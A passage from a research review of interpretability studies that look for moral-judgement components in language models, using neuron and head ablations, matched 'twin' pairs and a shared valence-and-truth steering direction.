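The direction comes from a *Jacobian lens*, a method that estimates from the hidden state at each layer which words the model is about to produce. It was derived from words like "morality" rather than from the pairs, so its effect can't be a result of selecting and testing it on the same pairs. The features and neurons were chosen on one half of the pairs and removed on the other half.

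The evidence from neurons is the weakest. In several models, removing the neurons strengthened the preference on moral pairs, by up to 13%. Averaged over all 14 models, the published changes show the preference weakening by about half a percent. The four Llama models may really differ from the rest, but there is no general tendency.

### Twins that differ in who bears the harm

The moral pairs differ from the others in subject matter as well as in the type of norm. They mention theft and crying children, while the prudential pairs mention tents. A neuron that seems specific to morality might therefore be responding to dangerous situations, or to children.

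Liga and colleagues wrote 35 *twins* to separate these. In a typical twin, one pair is about driving off with or without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is about your own seatbelt. The situation, the verb and the change from "with" to "without" are the same, but neglecting the child's belt is a moral matter and neglecting your own is mainly imprudent. Three language models checked the twins in place of the annotators, after passing a test against them, and accepted both pairs in 23 of the 35. (They are more lenient than people. On the original pairs, they would have kept 14 of the 15 that the annotators rejected.)

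The neurons failed this test. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had weakened the preference by 9% on moral pairs and 1% on other norms, but it weakened the preference by 5.9% on the moral twins and 5.4% on the prudential ones. The neurons evidently respond more to the kind of situation than to whether the harm falls on someone else. Only the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters showed a larger fall for the moral twins, by one or two percentage points.

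The models' answers did distinguish the twins. The preference for the better version was larger for the moral twin in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. So models often treat a harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself, although hardly any of the components in the study reflect that difference. The cause must be somewhere the researchers did not look, or be spread too thinly for these methods to find.

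The hidden states also contain information about the standard. A classifier trained to separate the original moral pairs from other norms picked out the moral member in about 90% of the 35 twins. Liga and colleagues conclude that this information reflects the standard and not just the topic. This is probably right, but the moral member also tends to mention another person, often a vulnerable one. The classifier could not rely on mentions of people in general, because the etiquette pairs it was trained on include hosts and guests, but it could have learned to associate children and strangers with morality. Twins in which both members mention the same child, but the child is affected only in the moral one, would test this.

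Even the seatbelt twin is not perfectly matched. An adult can choose to take a risk, while a small child can't, so the moral version also differs in consent and responsibility. Any of these differences might explain the larger preference.

### Verdicts without evaluative words

Most of these experiments used the same answer words, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", for every kind of pair. This makes the comparison fair, but it might also be the only reason the located heads are shared across kinds of pair. Those heads might just help the model choose between pleasant and unpleasant words.

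To test this, Liga and colleagues showed the models both versions of each pair as Option A and Option B, ended the prompt with "I choose Option", and compared the scores for the two letters. Each pair appeared in both orders. The models chose the better version for a median of 90% of the pairs.

Ablating the located heads removed 24% of this preference on moral pairs and 21% on other norms, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads. But the located heads had a larger effect than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other norms, and in two models ablating them increased the preference. In a control task, where the models had to say which option contained a certain word, ablating the located heads had about as little effect as ablating random ones. In some models, the heads therefore do more than select evaluative words, but the evidence for a general evaluation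 circuit is clearly weaker when the answer is a choice.

The other limits mostly concern scale and format. Apart from the ETHICS sentences, the prompts are short phrases with obvious answers, not dilemmas in which considerations conflict. A model could use shared heads to classify cruelty as bad and a separate mechanism to weigh one life against five. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people use, and the instruction-tuned models ran without their chat format.

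### One axis for "good" and "true"

Difference vectors, like the located heads, suggest that models judge different things in a similar way. Liga and colleagues computed these vectors between better and worse versions of matched prompts. Three quarters of the way through the model, the vector from moral pairs alone and the vector from other norms alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the vector from other norms made all 14 models evaluate moral, normative and descriptive phrases more favourably.

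Directions for manners or prudence might well share the component that Reblitz-Richardson found in six moral directions and describes as specific to morality.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had already proposed a broader overlap. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements on subjects such as abortion. Using a balanced subset, they found the direction along which the model's hidden states varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and scores along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers.

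Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It influenced choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between words like "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues call the direction the *valence-assent axis*, because it seems to represent both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim as true.

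To test the link with truth, Lu and colleagues found a second axis from simple statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". When they scored these statements on both axes, the scores correlated at 0.995. This doesn't imply that the axes are almost identical. If all true statements had the hidden state (1, 1) and all false ones (−1, −1), scores along the horizontal and vertical axes would correlate perfectly, although the axes are at right angles. The correlation shows that both axes separate true from false statements. The steering experiments, which had similar effects in eight instruction-tuned models, are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

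Steering also changed the models' reasoning. When steered towards a false answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, Qwen wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. If something similar happens with moral questions, the reasons a model gives may follow from its verdict instead of producing it.

The two studies support each other but test different claims. Lu and colleagues show that one direction can move many kinds of judgement, which leaves open whether moral judgements also have components of their own. Liga and colleagues measure how much the same heads matter for each kind of judgement, which limits how specific those heads can be. They also test judgements of taste, which Lu and colleagues did not, and find that the located heads matter about as much for these as for moral judgements (ratios of 1.09 with the cue and 0.91 without). Both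 groups used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so measuring the angle between their two directions in that model would be a simple way to check whether they found the same thing.
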